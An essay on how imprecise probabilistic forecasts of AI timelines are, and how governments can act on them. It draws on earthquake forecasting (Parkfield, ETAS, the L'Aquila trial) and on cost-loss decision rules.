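# Imprecise probabilistic forecasts and decisions about AI timelines

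## What makes a forecast imprecise

An AI timeline is a forecast of how long it will be until artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated level of capability or has a stated effect on the world. Governments need such forecasts because a treaty, a regulator or a new unemployment scheme takes years to set up. A government has to decide now whether to begin, but the change it is preparing for may come in two years or in thirty, and nobody can tell it which. Governments already prepare for other events that experts cannot date. Cities write building codes without knowing when the next large earthquake will come, and states keep up alliances without knowing when the next war will start.

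People can answer the question "when?" with a point prediction or a probabilistic forecast. A point prediction is a claim that an event will happen at one stated time, such as "in 2030". A probabilistic forecast states how likely the event is within some period, or how its probability is spread over the years. The period a probability applies to is its forecast window. Someone who gives a 28% chance of an event before January 2029 has not predicted that it will happen by then, or that it won't.

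### Four kinds of imprecision

Critics often call probabilistic forecasts of AI too imprecise to use. This complaint conflates four different problems, and fixing one does little or nothing to fix the others.

A forecast may have a wide probability distribution. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives his own as an example. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) puts even odds on transformative AI by 2038, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years and a 90% chance that it arrives within 100 years, so his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Only evidence about the world can narrow a distribution this wide, and much of the evidence now coming in is not the kind that would. For example, METR, a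 research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has grown along a fairly regular trend. But as Ord pointed out in an interview summarised by Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, nobody knows what task length corresponds to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Even if the trend continued perfectly, it might therefore not give a date for AGI.

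Coarse rounding is a simpler source of imprecision. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, was telling people "around 2030". In January 2026 his recorded median was December 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) charts old forecasts by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, and it had to assume the middle of the year where only a year was available. Similarly, Ord's "about 1 in 5" for transformative AI within five years could mean 18% or 22%. Asking the forecaster for another digit is an easy fix, though the extra digit may not be informative.

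Some people decline to give a single probability and instead offer a range, or a set of probabilities with none singled out. This is imprecise probability in the strict sense, which is easily confused with a wide distribution. Ord overlays three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Suppose that for some date the three curves gave 60%, 30% and 10%. A reader who trusts the three equally can average them to get 33%, and doing the same for every date produces one broad curve. Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than such a mixture. A reader who sees no grounds for any particular weighting can say only "somewhere from 10% to 60%". The broad curve still gives one number for any date, which an official can weigh against the cost of a precaution. The range gives no such number, so using it requires a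 separate theory of how to decide. Narrowing the range requires a reason to trust one forecaster more than another, or evidence that rules out one of the curves.

Lastly, the event itself may be vague. A forecaster can give AGI by 2032 a probability of exactly 50%, and two people can still look at the same AI systems in 2032 and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A better definition of AGI might help where adding digits to the probability would not, although it has drawbacks of its own.

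### Kokotajlo's distribution

Ord's main worked example is Kokotajlo's forecast, as of early 2026, of when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The example shows how little a single year can convey about a forecast, even when the forecaster has been entirely open about his numbers.

The mode is the single most likely year, which for Kokotajlo is 2028. He gives only a 27% chance that the system will exist by then, because his probability curve rises steeply to its peak and then declines over decades, so most of the probability falls after 2028. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, and his falls in 2030. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance that the event falls before this range and a 10% chance that it falls after.

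From the spring of 2026, a median in 2030 becomes "four years", which is already rounded, since the median was nearer five years away when it stood at December 2030. Ord expects almost everyone who hears "four years" to understand something like "between three and five years", or roughly spring 2029 to spring 2031. Kokotajlo puts 35% on the whole presidential term from January 2029 to January 2033, so he must put less than 35% on those two years within it. The listener therefore believes something that Kokotajlo himself thinks is probably false. Ord suggests that a smart policy-maker who had the curve explained to them would reply that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord concedes that "no idea" understates how much information the curve contains, but he prefers it to "four years".

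Confusion between mode and median has already led people to misread AI forecasts. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team saw 2027 as close to the modal year when they published, and that Kokotajlo's median had by then moved later. Many readers took the title *AI 2027* for a point prediction. When the team released new forecasts some months afterwards, The Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, as the AI Futures Project complained. That comparison, from 2027 to December 2030, gives a shift of about three and a half years, whereas his median had moved about two and a half, from 2028 to December 2030. Other newspapers used a third figure, the date the team's computer model produces when every input is set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulated runs. The team shares some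 of the blame, since it admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

A forecast can also be quoted at a probability other than 50%. *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a forum post in favour of a treaty to ban superintelligent AI, argues that campaigners should quote the date by which the probability reaches 10% as the deadline, given what is at stake. That would move Kokotajlo's date from 2030 to 2027 without any change in his forecast. Quoting the 10%, 50% and 90% dates together takes one line and prevents most of these confusions.

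### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Forecasters seldom quote it, but it is the most useful quantity for a government that will still be making decisions in 2029 or 2033. It equals the probability of the event in that period divided by the probability that it has not happened before the period begins. In the table, the first column of figures is the split by US presidential term that Ord derives from Kokotajlo's distribution. The other two columns are calculated from the first, and the yearly figures assume that the risk is even within each term.

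| Period | Chance as seen in early 2026 | Hazard rate for the term | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 11% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 35 ÷ 72 = 49% | about 15% |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% | 13 ÷ 37 = 35% | about 10% |
| All later terms | 24% | | |

The third row is the most likely to mislead. Seen from 2026, the term that begins in 2033 has only a 13% chance, which an official might reasonably treat as remote, but the figure is low mostly because the event will probably have happened already. If no such system had appeared by January 2033, the administration taking office then would face a 35% chance during its own four years, higher than the 28% facing the present one, so seven years without such a system would not be a reason to stop preparing. The 35% assumes that nothing else had been learned in the meantime,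 though a great deal would have been.

The rate does fall after the second term, though, and Wiblin reports several reasons from Ord why it might. Computing power for AI has grown quickly in part because companies spent more money and diverted existing chip capacity to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. If scale alone has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s, that would also be some evidence that the field needs a new idea, which might take a long time to find. These may not be Kokotajlo's reasons, but they are consistent with the shape of Kokotajlo's curve.

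In the same table, Kokotajlo's figures give a 28% chance that the event comes during this presidency and a 72% chance that it takes longer, so someone who says "it may come during this presidency" and someone who says "it will probably take longer" can both be right. Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement about AI timelines is of this kind, with people who worry about catastrophe and people who are excited about AI both talking about the early years because so much would follow if the event came then, while more conservative people talk about whichever years are likelier. Ord's version of the cautious claim is that 10 to 20 years is more likely than just a few. He says this is true on his own distribution, but it isn't on Kokotajlo's, which gives at most 14% to the years from 2037 to 2050, half of what it gives the current term. The two men therefore do disagree, but by less than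 comparing 2030 with 2038 would suggest.

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord said that the best single summary of when AGI will come is "we don't know", but he worried that a minister might take this as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient, so long as some expert finds it credible. In the essay, he compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, since the experts find that credible too. Given a wide distribution, the mayor has to take both possibilities into account.

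All these figures reflect forecasts at one point in time. In April 2026, a few weeks after Ord's essay, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which would put Kokotajlo's at around the middle of 2029. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. The same arithmetic applies to the newer numbers.

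### Vague events

Even if a forecaster's probabilities are as good as possible, the forecast is imprecise if the event is vaguely defined. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud from below, but the mist thickens and thins so gradually as they climb that they can't agree on when they enter or leave it. Yet they were certainly inside it at some point and above it later, and expecting a cloud helped them plan, because they roped themselves together in case of poor visibility. In this comparison, superintelligence is the clear air above the cloud. Ord considers both concepts useful for planning from a distance but poor at close range. He thinks we have already reached the haze at the cloud's edge, since an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems should count as AGI. He would set the bar higher but accepts that the point is debatable.

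For planning he therefore prefers a later threshold, the point at which AI brings civilisation-scale changes. His three illustrations are that AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, that it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that it has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. Readers objected online that these could arrive years apart. One found it plausible that the ability to take over would come well after the other two, and said that a proper forecast would need three separate but related distributions. Another replied that AI able to do the second and third would also be doing AI research at enormous speed, so the first could not be far behind. If the reply is right, the vagueness matters little, but if the objection is right, a single median of 2038 blends three dates, and a labour ministry and a defence ministry should not both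 plan around it.

Ord granted that his milestones are vague and could be reached at different times, but he knew of no crisp definition that would serve his purpose. He wants to forecast a deadline, the date by which people must have solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, or have paused its development. With a checkable event such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, one would still have to forecast how that event relates to the deadline. The forecast would also depend on the last 1% of jobs, which people might keep for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the danger. His argument seems right. A sharper question moves some of the uncertainty from the definition to the link between the measured event and the outcome that matters, so the total may not fall by much.

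Written criteria don't always settle the meaning either. Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities, defines a weak form of AGI as a single unified system that can pass four tests: a version of the Turing test (passing for human in conversation), a set of language puzzles, the mathematics section of a US university entrance exam, and an old video game. In the comments under *AI Risk timelines*, one reader argued that a single network trained on just those four tasks would qualify without being general or dangerous. The post's author took "unified" to require a system that could also do many other things. If forecasters on the site divide in the same way, their median combines answers to two different questions.

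Ord's own essay has a small slip of this kind. Kokotajlo's distribution is for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but when Ord splits it by presidential term, he calls the event "transformative AI", which is his own, more demanding threshold. Whether this matters depends on what "matches top experts" means. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord argued that even an extraordinarily intelligent system might start out like a brilliant new graduate and need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. If matching top experts includes matching that sort of experience, most of the delay comes before Kokotajlo's milestone, and 28% is still roughly the chance of transformative AI by January 2029. If it doesn't, the chance is lower, perhaps much lower.

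## Why earthquake science gives probabilities and not dates

Seismologists tried for decades to predict the dates of earthquakes, but they now mostly issue probabilities. One might expect dates to be more achievable in seismology than in any other field. Instruments record each earthquake's time, place and magnitude, and people seldom argue afterwards about whether it happened. Seismologists also have catalogues of many thousands of past earthquakes to learn from.

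Seismologists call a point prediction a "prediction" and a probabilistic forecast a "forecast", and both specify a place, a magnitude and a time. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. The prediction is a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in San Francisco at 10:30 on a named morning, and the forecast is a 30% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more around Los Angeles within ten years. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a prediction may come with a margin of error and a stated confidence, as the most famous American prediction did.

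### The Parkfield experiment

Parkfield is a hamlet on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 21.9 years apart. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had the same epicentre and magnitude, the fault ruptured in the same direction, and a magnitude 5.1 shock came 17 minutes before each of them. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) concluded from this record that the next earthquake was due before 1993.

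Bakun and Lindh assumed that plate movement loads the fault by 2.8 cm a year and that each earthquake releases about 60 cm of slip, so the fault takes about 21 years to reload. In this model the fault must slip once the stress reaches the strength of the rock, so an earthquake can come early, if a nearby shock triggers it, but not late. The 1934 earthquake had come a decade early, so they treated it as triggered and left it out. A straight line through the other five dates gave January 1988 as the date of the next earthquake, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years on either side.

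A note at the end of their paper warns that the 95% interval has very limited significance because it rests on so few dates. The note also gives two other figures for the chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993. A separate analysis of long-term probabilities gave 67%. If earthquakes instead arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance over the 8.2 years from the start of 1985 is 1 − exp(−8.2/21.9), or 31%. The same short history supported 95%, 67% or 31%, depending on how much regularity the forecaster assumed. A reader with no reason to prefer one assumption could have averaged the three figures and said 64%.

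The 95% figure became famous. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which reviews such claims for the US government, endorsed the prediction. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, it was the first prediction the council had approved. Scientists then filled the area with instruments to detect any warning signs. They had some reason to hope for them, because an irrigation pipe crossing the fault had broken about nine hours before the 1966 earthquake.

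The window closed with no earthquake. "The assumptions that went into our hypothesis were wrong," John Langbein, the scientist then in charge, told the Los Angeles Times (1993). The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the deadline. It had a magnitude of 6.0 and struck the expected stretch of fault, so Bakun and Lindh had been right about the place and the size. But the fault ruptured from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction to the earlier earthquakes, and there was no foreshock. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reported that the instruments picked up no significant warning signal of any kind, even though this was the best-recorded earthquake in the world up to then.

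Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, rejected the idea that the 2004 earthquake was the predicted one arriving late, because it differed in character from the prediction and because a simple chance model would have led one to expect something like it anyway. The 1985 figures support their view. The confident forecast gave a 5% chance of no earthquake by the spring of 1993, and the constant-rate assumption gave 69%, so the miss was nearly 14 times as likely if there was no cycle. A constant rate also gives about a 40% chance that the wait would last until September 2004 or longer. One miss can't prove that Parkfield earthquakes are random, and Harris and Arrowsmith allowed that their timing may not be, but it is strong evidence against the model in which they can't be late. Jackson and Kagan also suspected that the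 apparent regularity came from the way seismologists had picked out magnitude 6 events.

### The argument over prediction, 1997 to 1999

Parkfield was one of several disappointments. Japanese researchers had been expecting a great earthquake in the Tokai region since 1976, but it had not come. Severe earthquakes struck California in 1989, 1992 and 1994 and Kobe in 1995, all on faults for which nobody had issued a long-term prediction. The February 1975 earthquake in Haicheng, China, which believers in prediction could cite as a success, followed a day of shocks strong enough for residents to feel. Officials claimed to have foreseen it and saved the population, but an official Chinese publication later put the deaths at 1,328. The next year, an earthquake that nobody had predicted killed at least 240,000 people in Tangshan.

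In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) argued that a useful prediction has to be reliable and precise enough to justify the cost of acting on it. They gave two main reasons to think that no earthquake prediction would meet this standard.

One argument was that the Earth's crust is in a state of self-organised criticality, like a sandpile so steep that one more grain may move a few others or bring down a whole slope. Any small earthquake then has some chance of growing into a large one, and whether it does depends on fine details of stress and rock over a large volume that nobody can measure. The other argument was based on the record of precursors, the signs that supposedly come before an earthquake, such as changes in groundwater, electrical signals or strange animal behaviour. Researchers had claimed thousands of them, nearly always after the earthquake.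 A group of prediction researchers invited nominations for the best candidates and received 31, none of which fully met the group's criteria.

Geller and colleagues thought it made no practical difference whether earthquake prediction was impossible or "just fiendishly difficult". In their view, each failed attempt lowers the probability that the next will succeed, so governments should spend their money elsewhere.

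Max Wyss, a seismologist at the University of Alaska, replied in the same journal that the title was too strong. In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, Wyss (1997) wrote that foreshocks come days to months before 10 to 30% of large earthquakes. He argued that some process must be preparing the fault, and that scientists could predict earthquakes if they could detect it. He also rejected the idea that earthquakes occur at random, because strain builds up over decades or centuries before an earthquake releases it, and a large one cannot happen where no strain has accumulated. Two other critics, Richard Aceves and Stephen Park, argued that a century of failures was weaker evidence against geophysical methods than it seemed, because those methods were only a few decades old and quite different from earlier ones.

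Geller and colleagues answered with a comparison to car accidents. Speeding often comes before a crash, but few cases of speeding lead to one, and nobody can tell from a driver's speeding when or where he will crash. Similarly, a small earthquake counts as a foreshock only when a larger one follows, and nobody had found a way to tell beforehand which small earthquakes would be foreshocks.

This answer seems decisive against naming dates, at least with the methods then available. Wyss's point about strain still holds, but strain takes centuries to build up, so it helps a planner judge where to expect large earthquakes and gives very little information about which year. He was also right that failing to find precursors doesn't prove that none exist. Neither side disputed that the probability of an earthquake varies from place to place and rises after other earthquakes, and the field later built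 on that.

In 1999 the journal *Nature* ran a seven-week online debate on whether reliably predicting individual earthquakes was a realistic goal. Ian Main's contribution (translated into Turkish as *Tek Tek Depremleri Güvenilir bir Şekilde Öndeyilemek Gerçekçi bir Hedef mi?*) contrasted earthquakes with natural disasters that do give warning, such as the 1980 eruption of Mount St Helens. Before that eruption, the ground bulged by up to a metre a day and thousands of small earthquakes shook the volcano. The contributors did not agree. According to *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026), the debate moved the field from asking whether earthquakes are predictable to measuring how predictable they are and testing forecasts against later earthquakes.

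### Long-term hazard and short-term clustering

Seismologists now produce forecasts on two timescales. A long-term hazard forecast estimates how often earthquakes of each size will strike a region over a period of decades and how hard they will shake the ground. Japan's published probabilities for the Nankai Trough, a fault zone off its Pacific coast, are an example. Engineers use these forecasts to write building codes. They don't need a date because a building stands for a long time. Suppose a damaging earthquake strikes a town once every 300 years on average. If the rate is constant, a building that stands for 50 years has about a 15% chance of experiencing one, which is enough to justify stronger walls whichever year the earthquake comes.

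A short-term forecast covers the next day or week and relies on the fact that earthquakes cluster. The standard model is ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988. The name comes from the idea that each earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more in turn, much as infections spread. In the version that Zhuang and Sornette set out, the expected rate of earthquakes at time *t* is

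λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

where the sum runs over every earlier earthquake *i*, with magnitude *mᵢ* and time *tᵢ*.

The first term, μ, is the background rate, the rate of earthquakes that slow plate movement would produce even if no earthquake set off another. In versions of the model that include location, μ is much higher along active faults than elsewhere.

The function κ(m) = A exp(α(m − m₀)) gives the expected number of earthquakes that a shock of magnitude *m* triggers directly. *m₀* is the smallest magnitude included in the model, *A* is the expected number triggered by a shock of that size, and α determines how fast the number grows with magnitude. A large earthquake triggers many more on average than a small one, but small ones are so common that their combined effect also matters.

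The function g(t) = ((p − 1)/c)(1 + t/c)^−p describes how those triggered earthquakes are spread over time. The constant *c* is usually a short time, and *p* is a little above 1. After the first moments, the rate of triggered earthquakes is roughly inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so ten days after a shock it is about a tenth of what it was after one day. The rate falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so a region can stay more active than usual long after a large earthquake.

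These pieces combine into the branching ratio, the average number of earthquakes that one earthquake triggers directly. It has to be below 1, or the sequence would grow without limit. Zhuang and Sornette set it at 0.81 in one of their simulations, which means that 81% of all earthquakes are triggered by earlier ones and the long-run rate is about five times the background rate.

The model draws the magnitude of every new earthquake from the same distribution, regardless of what came before. Under this distribution, the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, so about one in 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more reaches magnitude 6. A swarm of small shocks can make a disaster more likely by raising the expected number of earthquakes, but it gives no sign that one is coming because it doesn't change the chance that any given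 earthquake will be large. If recent activity is expected to trigger an extra 0.1 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more tomorrow, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of one reaching magnitude 6.

Fitting such a model takes a great many events, and small earthquakes supply them. Forecasters of AGI have no equivalent catalogue.

### What is predictable and what is not

Zhuang and Sornette define predictability as the amount by which knowledge of a process reduces uncertainty, compared with complete randomness. In their example, a fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty per toss, the most a coin can have. A coin that lands heads a quarter of the time carries about 0.81 bits, so knowing its bias reduces uncertainty by about 0.19 bits per toss, but someone who knows the bias will still often be wrong about the next toss. For earthquakes, complete randomness means a constant rate, and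 the reduction in uncertainty comes from knowing when the rate is above or below its average.

By this measure, they find real predictability in time, nearly all of it from clustering. They also find it in space, partly from clustering and partly because background activity concentrates along faults and plate boundaries. They find almost none in magnitude. The one widely accepted refinement of the Gutenberg–Richter law is that the very largest earthquakes are rarer than it implies, because the energy the Earth can release is limited.

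Wyss rested much of his case on foreshocks, but these are mostly what ETAS would produce anyway. Sometimes a triggered earthquake is larger than the one that triggered it, and people call the earlier one a foreshock. Zhuang and Sornette report that most of the studies they review support this reading, and they attribute much of the contrary evidence to how researchers fitted the model or to small earthquakes missing from the catalogues. They also describe the idea behind Parkfield, that a stretch of fault repeats its own characteristic earthquake at regular intervals, as an oversimplification.

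Researchers still dispute whether the size of one earthquake depends on the size of earlier ones. Some analyses find a weak dependence, but in others it disappears after correcting for the small shocks that instruments miss just after a large one. Zhuang and Sornette disagree about how careful one of the main studies was, but both consider a strong and useful dependence unlikely and don't rule out a subtle one. Sornette has also proposed that some of the greatest earthquakes are "dragon kings", which grow by a different mechanism and might therefore be easier to foresee. The evidence so far is suggestive and comes from looking back at past earthquakes.

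It may be possible to forecast earthquakes better than ETAS does. If a model forecasts real earthquakes better than the artificial ones it generates, real earthquakes must follow some pattern that the model leaves out. Some researchers think this may be true of ETAS, because real faults confine earthquakes in ways that simple simulations don't. No one has yet used such a pattern, or any signal other than past earthquakes, to reliably improve official forecasts.

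### A thousandfold increase to less than 1%

In 2009 an international commission of ten scientists, chaired by Thomas Jordan, reviewed what short-term earthquake forecasting could offer decision-makers. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) summarises the findings and reports that, under favourable conditions, clustering models can give a large earthquake a probability 100 to 1,000 times its long-term value. Seismologists call this multiple the probability gain. The resulting probability is typically still below 1% a day, even in very active regions.

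Both statements can be true because the starting probability is so low. An earthquake that strikes a town once in 300 years has about a 0.0009% chance of happening on an average day. A gain of 100 raises that to 0.09%, and a gain of 1,000 raises it to 0.9%. An official may want to evacuate the town after hearing only the gain, or do nothing after hearing only the daily probability. The commission was set up because officials in an Italian city had faced a high gain and a low probability. It looked at six countries with high earthquake risk and found that none had systematically worked out what people should do in that situation.

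### L'Aquila

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, in central Italy, and some schools evacuated their pupils. From February the press reported a series of predictions by Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory who measured radon gas with detectors he had built. Some residents left their towns because of these predictions. At least two were false alarms, and Jordan found no hard evidence that Giuliani ever passed on a valid prediction of the main earthquake. Government scientists correctly responded that no proven method of prediction existed, that swarms of small earthquakes were common in the region and that a larger earthquake remained unlikely, but people stayed worried.

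On 30 March a magnitude 4.2 shock struck, the largest so far. The next day Italy's Department of Civil Protection convened its Major Risk Commission, unusually, in L'Aquila. Before the meeting, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official in a phone call that investigators recorded that "we want to reassure the public" and that the meeting was more of a media operation.

*New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi, 2013) lists the three conclusions in the minutes of the scientists' meeting: earthquakes can't be predicted deterministically, the L'Aquila region has the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and a large earthquake in the short term was unlikely. But the minutes came out only after the earthquake. The public had instead heard the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, say at a press conference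 before the meeting that scientists saw "no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy.

That was wrong, because in a clustering model each tremor raises the chance of a larger earthquake. The energy argument also fails because small tremors release too little energy. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so even 100 magnitude 4 tremors would have released less than 4% as much energy as the larger earthquake.

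Late on 5 April a magnitude 3.9 shock hit the city. Many families there customarily spend the night outdoors after a tremor like that. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed it with his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter, remembered the official statements that each shock made a large one less likely, and persuaded them to stay inside. The magnitude 6.3 main earthquake came a few hours later. Their building collapsed, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people. In all, the earthquake killed 309 people, injured more than 1,500 and left tens of thousands without homes.

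In June 2010 prosecutors charged six scientists and De Bernardinis with manslaughter. Scientific societies around the world protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The case the prosecutors eventually filed instead accused the seven of a "generic and ineffective" risk assessment and of giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. In October 2012 the court sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome a year later.

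Jordan saw no merit in the prosecution, but he thought the system for giving advice had failed. He estimated that a week before the earthquake, the odds were more than 100 to 1 against a large shock, although the swarm had raised its probability perhaps 100-fold above the long-term average. The authorities could have told residents both facts and advised them on simple precautions. Instead, Giuliani's predictions drew them into a yes-or-no question they could not answer, whether a larger earthquake was coming. Their attempts to calm people came across as a promise that none was coming.

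The commission's main lesson was that governments should separate the roles of scientific adviser and decision-maker. The adviser estimates how likely an earthquake is, and the decision-maker weighs the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed earthquake. An adviser who answers "no danger" does both jobs, because the answer includes a judgement that a chance of under 1% is not worth acting on. Nobody has asked the adviser to make that judgement, and the public has no chance to see it. The commission therefore recommended that scientists state probabilities and let the civil authorities decide whether to act.

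Most of its other recommendations make that division workable. Agencies should publish short-term probabilities regularly, not only in crises, so that people learn what the numbers mean before they need them. They should continuously test their models against new earthquakes and rival models. Governments should decide in advance which probability triggers which level of alert by comparing costs and benefits, as researchers later did for an evacuation of L'Aquila. In Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Forces Geologists to Rethink Risk*, Jordan added that scientists should give numerical odds, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, instead of saying "low chance" as they now tend to, and should explain how uncertain those odds are. The volcanologist Stephen Sparks also wanted them to state how far the odds had risen above the normal level.

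Jordan admitted that the Californian council he sat on did not meet these standards. He also warned against letting short-term forecasts distract from long-term ones, which he thought did more to protect people because they guide building codes and the strengthening of old buildings. In L'Aquila, the minutes of 31 March already included the long-term warning, which would have been just as true without the swarm.

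## When a probability is high enough to justify action

The commission that reviewed the L'Aquila earthquake wanted governments to decide in advance which probability should trigger which response. Weather forecasters can work this out with the cost-loss model, a simple method from the early twentieth century. Richardson uses it in *Predictability and economic value* to answer the common complaint that probabilities are no use to people who have to make yes-or-no decisions.

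### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a council has to decide whether to grit its roads tonight. Gritting costs *C*. If ice forms on untreated roads, the accidents and delays cost *L*, and gritting prevents a share *e* of that loss. Let *p* be the probability of ice. If the council grits, it pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L, because grit doesn't prevent every accident. If it does nothing, it expects to lose pL. Gritting is cheaper on average when

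C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL)

The action threshold is the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. It equals the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If gritting the roads costs a council £10,000 and would prevent 80% of a £100,000 loss from ice, the threshold is 10,000 ÷ 80,000, or 12.5%. So the council should grit on a night with a 15% chance of ice, even though ice probably won't form.

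Richardson assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss, so his threshold is C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. He collects estimates of this threshold for real decisions: 3% for drying raisins, 2 to 5% for orchard owners, 1 to 12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads. All of these are far below 50%, so a precaution is often justified even when the loss probably won't happen.

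Because thresholds differ so much, a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no forecast, which applies one threshold to everyone. Richardson studied a European weather centre's forecasts of rain five days ahead. A single run of the model, which gives a yes or a no, was worth up to 40% as much as perfect foresight to people with thresholds around 30%, but nothing to people with thresholds below 20% or above 60%. Probabilities from many runs were worth more to every user. A median date has the same weakness as the single run. A ministry that assumes AI will arrive in the median year, and not before, is in effect using a threshold of 50%, which is too high for most precautions.

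### When the assumptions fail

Applying the rule requires estimates of the costs and losses, which for an evacuation include a monetary value for lives. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) calculates the probability at which evacuating people from a volcanic field in New Zealand would break even. The threshold is about 0.3% for a one-month evacuation with a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, and about 2% for a three-month evacuation with a life valued at NZ$1.8 million. A 5% chance of an eruption reaching people would therefore justify evacuation under both sets of assumptions, a 1% chance would justify it only with the shorter evacuation and higher value per life, and a 0.1% chance would not justify it under either.

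A decision-maker can often use average costs when the costs are merely uncertain, but averaging can't settle a disagreement about what to value. Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori (2019), in *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk*, call this a political decision and argue that politicians often fail to make it. The disagreement is much wider for AI, because some people count the loss of human control over the future and others count only a few years of disruption. A large enough *L* would push the threshold close to zero and seem to justify almost any precaution, but *C* could also be very large, because it has to include everything the precaution gives up. For a long halt to AI development, that might include cures and economic growth.

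The rule also assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average cost. A government may reasonably care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated a month of daily warnings for a hazard that strikes about one day in 30, with a threshold of 10%. The warning system with the lowest average loss gave false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, while the system that best limited losses in unusually bad months gave false alarms on 23%. By Stephenson's formula, the second system also warned of about 75% of the events, compared with 47% for the first. Someone who fears large losses should therefore usually act at a lower probability than C/(eL).

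There is an exception when the precaution might fail completely. If *e* is 50%, the precaution might reliably halve the loss, or it might have an even chance of preventing all of it or none. The average loss is the same, but in the second case the government may pay for the precaution and still suffer the entire loss, which is worse than not acting, so a risk-averse government should prefer a precaution that reliably halves the loss.

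The last assumption is that each decision can be considered separately. Richardson derives the rule from average costs over many similar occasions, which suits a council that grits roads every winter, but transformative AI will arrive at most once. One can still defend the rule for single events, since a government faces many different risks and will do better overall by applying the rule to all of them. This defence is weaker when a loss is so large that no later success could make up for it, and the argument for caution about extreme losses matters most in those cases.

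Earlier decisions also change the threshold for later ones. If people stop responding after several false alarms, *e* falls and the threshold for the next warning rises. A town that has already strengthened its buildings has less to lose from staying, so its threshold for evacuation is higher too.

### What it is worth to settle a disagreement

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if an uncertainty is resolved first. An invented example shows how it depends on the threshold. A government is considering a standby scheme to support workers if AI causes mass unemployment. It asks two equally credible forecasters how likely mass unemployment from AI is within five years. One says 15% and the other says 60%, so the government uses the average, 37.5%. Assume for now that the scheme is ready as soon as the government pays for it.

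Suppose the scheme is cheap relative to the losses it would prevent, so that it is worth paying for if the probability is above 10%. Both forecasters give probabilities above 10%, so the government should pay for the scheme on either forecast. It would gain nothing from learning which forecaster is right, because its decision would be the same.

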